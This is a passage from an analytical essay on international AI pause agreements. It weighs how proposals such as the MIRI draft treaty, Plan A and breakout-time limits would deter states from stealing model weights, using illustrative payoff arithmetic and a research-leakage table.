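A state caught in a lab's network might claim that the draft protects it. Members promise not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", a treaty term for tools that check compliance from a distance, such as satellites. The definition includes cyber capabilities, so the intruder could say it was checking for forbidden training. A clause stating that copying weights never counts as verification would remove this excuse.

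### Why a state might fear losing the agreement

A state may decide against theft because it values the agreement more than the weights. Suppose, in invented units, that the weights are worth 10 to a state and the agreement is worth 50. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success and its only downside is the risk of ending the agreement, it is worthwhile only when that risk is below 10%. If a freeze made the weights worth 40, the threshold would rise to 40%. If the state's own models could nearly match the stolen ones, so that the weights were worth only 1, it would fall to 1%.

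China might value an agreement highly. *Introducing Plan A* argues that an enforced tie would be better for China than a race it is losing. A theft that restarted the race would put the agreement at risk, and the stolen model would soon be out of date.

The rules for leaving a pause can give a thief more to lose. Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A thief that obeyed this rule when it left would keep the weights but lose most of the chips it needed to build on them.

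Plan A would place each side's new chips within its rival's reach, to make it more certain that they would be destroyed if the pause collapsed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side would destroy these data centres as it withdrew and fall back on a smaller stock of chips agreed in advance. But a side that had stolen a model might accept this loss, because it would still have the model for the race that followed.

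All this assumes the victim would end the agreement. It might tolerate the theft instead, so the threat of a smaller penalty may be more believable. The MIRI draft allows the council to demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make a violator give up chips, which would offset some of the time a stolen model saves.

The draft also lets a single state act without the council's approval, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. But the target must be working towards superintelligence or about to start, so, as in MAIM, stealing the weights is not enough. This avoids a war over a theft, but it also lets a state use a stolen model for surveillance or hacking without facing these measures. Criminals would still have to fear the police, but they are not party to an agreement that they could lose by stealing.

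### How much leaks when the weights are safe

Under Plan A, laboratories publish their research, and covert projects could use it. One of the plan's authors has compared this policy, called total research transparency, with two more secretive ones. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a closed site and the outside world would see only approved reports. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would stay inside for long periods and send out almost nothing.

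| Policy | Progress in ideas and data that leaks | Progress in weights defended | Total progress that leaks | Safety information that gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

These figures are rough personal guesses. The original heading also describes the 67%, 47% and 14% as progress "defended", which must be a mistake. The totals fit only if the percentages show what leaks, with ideas and weights each counting for half:

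- Total research transparency: 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%
- Filtered transparency: 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 1% = 24%
- Algorithmic security: 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 0.1% = about 7%

If the percentages showed what was defended, the most open policy would leak 21.5% and the most secretive one 43%.

Under total research transparency, perfect protection of the weights would reduce total leakage only from 38.5% to 33.5%. If laboratories instead left the weights 90% defended but guarded their ideas as closely as under algorithmic security, total leakage would fall to 12%.

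The calculation treats ideas and weights as separate, although a finished model contains the benefit of the ideas behind it. If "90% defended" means a 10% chance that a thief gets everything, the expected total under the most open policy is 0.9 × 33.5% + 10%, or about 40%, so the overlap hardly matters. The assumption that half of progress comes from computing power matters more. If the share were 80%, the total would be about 21%, and weights would account for 8 of those percentage points.

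The table also describes a slowdown in which laboratories keep making discoveries. If the MIRI draft's ban on research largely stopped those discoveries, there would be few new ideas to leak, and existing weights would make up much more of what a thief could gain.

Plan A favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. If everyone can examine the research, outside experts are more likely to notice a mistake in a company's safety argument.

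A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead restrict advanced research to people with security clearances. China and the United States would each have officials working in the other's laboratories. Another commenter asked how the deal could survive the discovery of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know the method and could use it secretly. The first commenter answered that this situation would still be better than publishing the method, but would probably end in extinction within three years. They favor secrecy because it would delay such a discovery, but they offer no way to keep the deal stable afterwards.

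### Breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would set the limits of a pause by breakout time, the time a violator would need to develop a dangerous capability from the models it already has. It follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. States would permit only AI models that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to make dangerous. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out a biological attack.

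The margin is large because the estimates could be badly wrong. Governments would still have time to react if a planned three years turned out to be one, but they might not if a planned one year turned out to be four months. The proposal's author thinks self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the present pace, so some existing models already exceed the limit. The proposal calls for destroying the weights of the strongest ones. Stricter chip limits would also lengthen the breakout time.

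This approach copes well with theft because the planners start their calculation from the best permitted model and assume that the violator already has a copy. Stealing that model would therefore not bring the thief closer to a dangerous model than they had allowed for. A lower limit would also narrow the gap between permitted and open-weight models, which would make a theft less valuable.

The limit could fall again after a leak. In the proposal's example, somebody publishes a method that makes AI development 20% more efficient. The authority in charge of the pause might then order the destruction of Model 8, the strongest permitted model, and return to Model 7.

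If a thief had stolen Model 8 itself, destroying it would be a mistake, because the honest owners would delete their copies and the thief would have the best model in the world. If a violator published the weights of a forbidden model, the proposal would lower the chip limits instead, which is also the better response to a theft.

A flexible limit would also let a state harm a rival by publishing a method just to force the rival to delete its best model. And inspectors could not be sure that an owner had deleted every copy.

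### Whether any terms could hold

Some critics think the rewards for cheating are too large for any agreement to survive. A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain power over every other state, and no sanction would outweigh that gain. In the units used earlier, a 10% chance of gaining 1,000 is worth 100, twice as much as the agreement.

This is a strong objection to terms that rely only on punishment. It is weaker against chip limits and good security, which reduce the cheater's chance of success. If that chance fell from 10% to 1%, it would be worth only 10, and a state that valued the agreement at 50 would have much less reason to cheat. Such a reduction depends on inspectors finding most of the chips and on nobody discovering a method that needs very few.

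Scher and colleagues see no benefit in building superintelligence, since they expect it to kill everyone, including its builders. A government that agreed would have no reason to run a covert project, though it might still steal weights for espionage. They acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty.

A state that expects an agreement to end soon has less to lose by stealing. Arms control agreements have varied widely in how long they last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before their suspension in 2023, while the Iran deal lasted barely two years. If the agreement in the earlier example were worth 10 instead of 50, theft would be worthwhile at any chance of collapse below 50%, instead of below 10%. The weights would also be worth less in a short pause, which would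 partly offset this effect.
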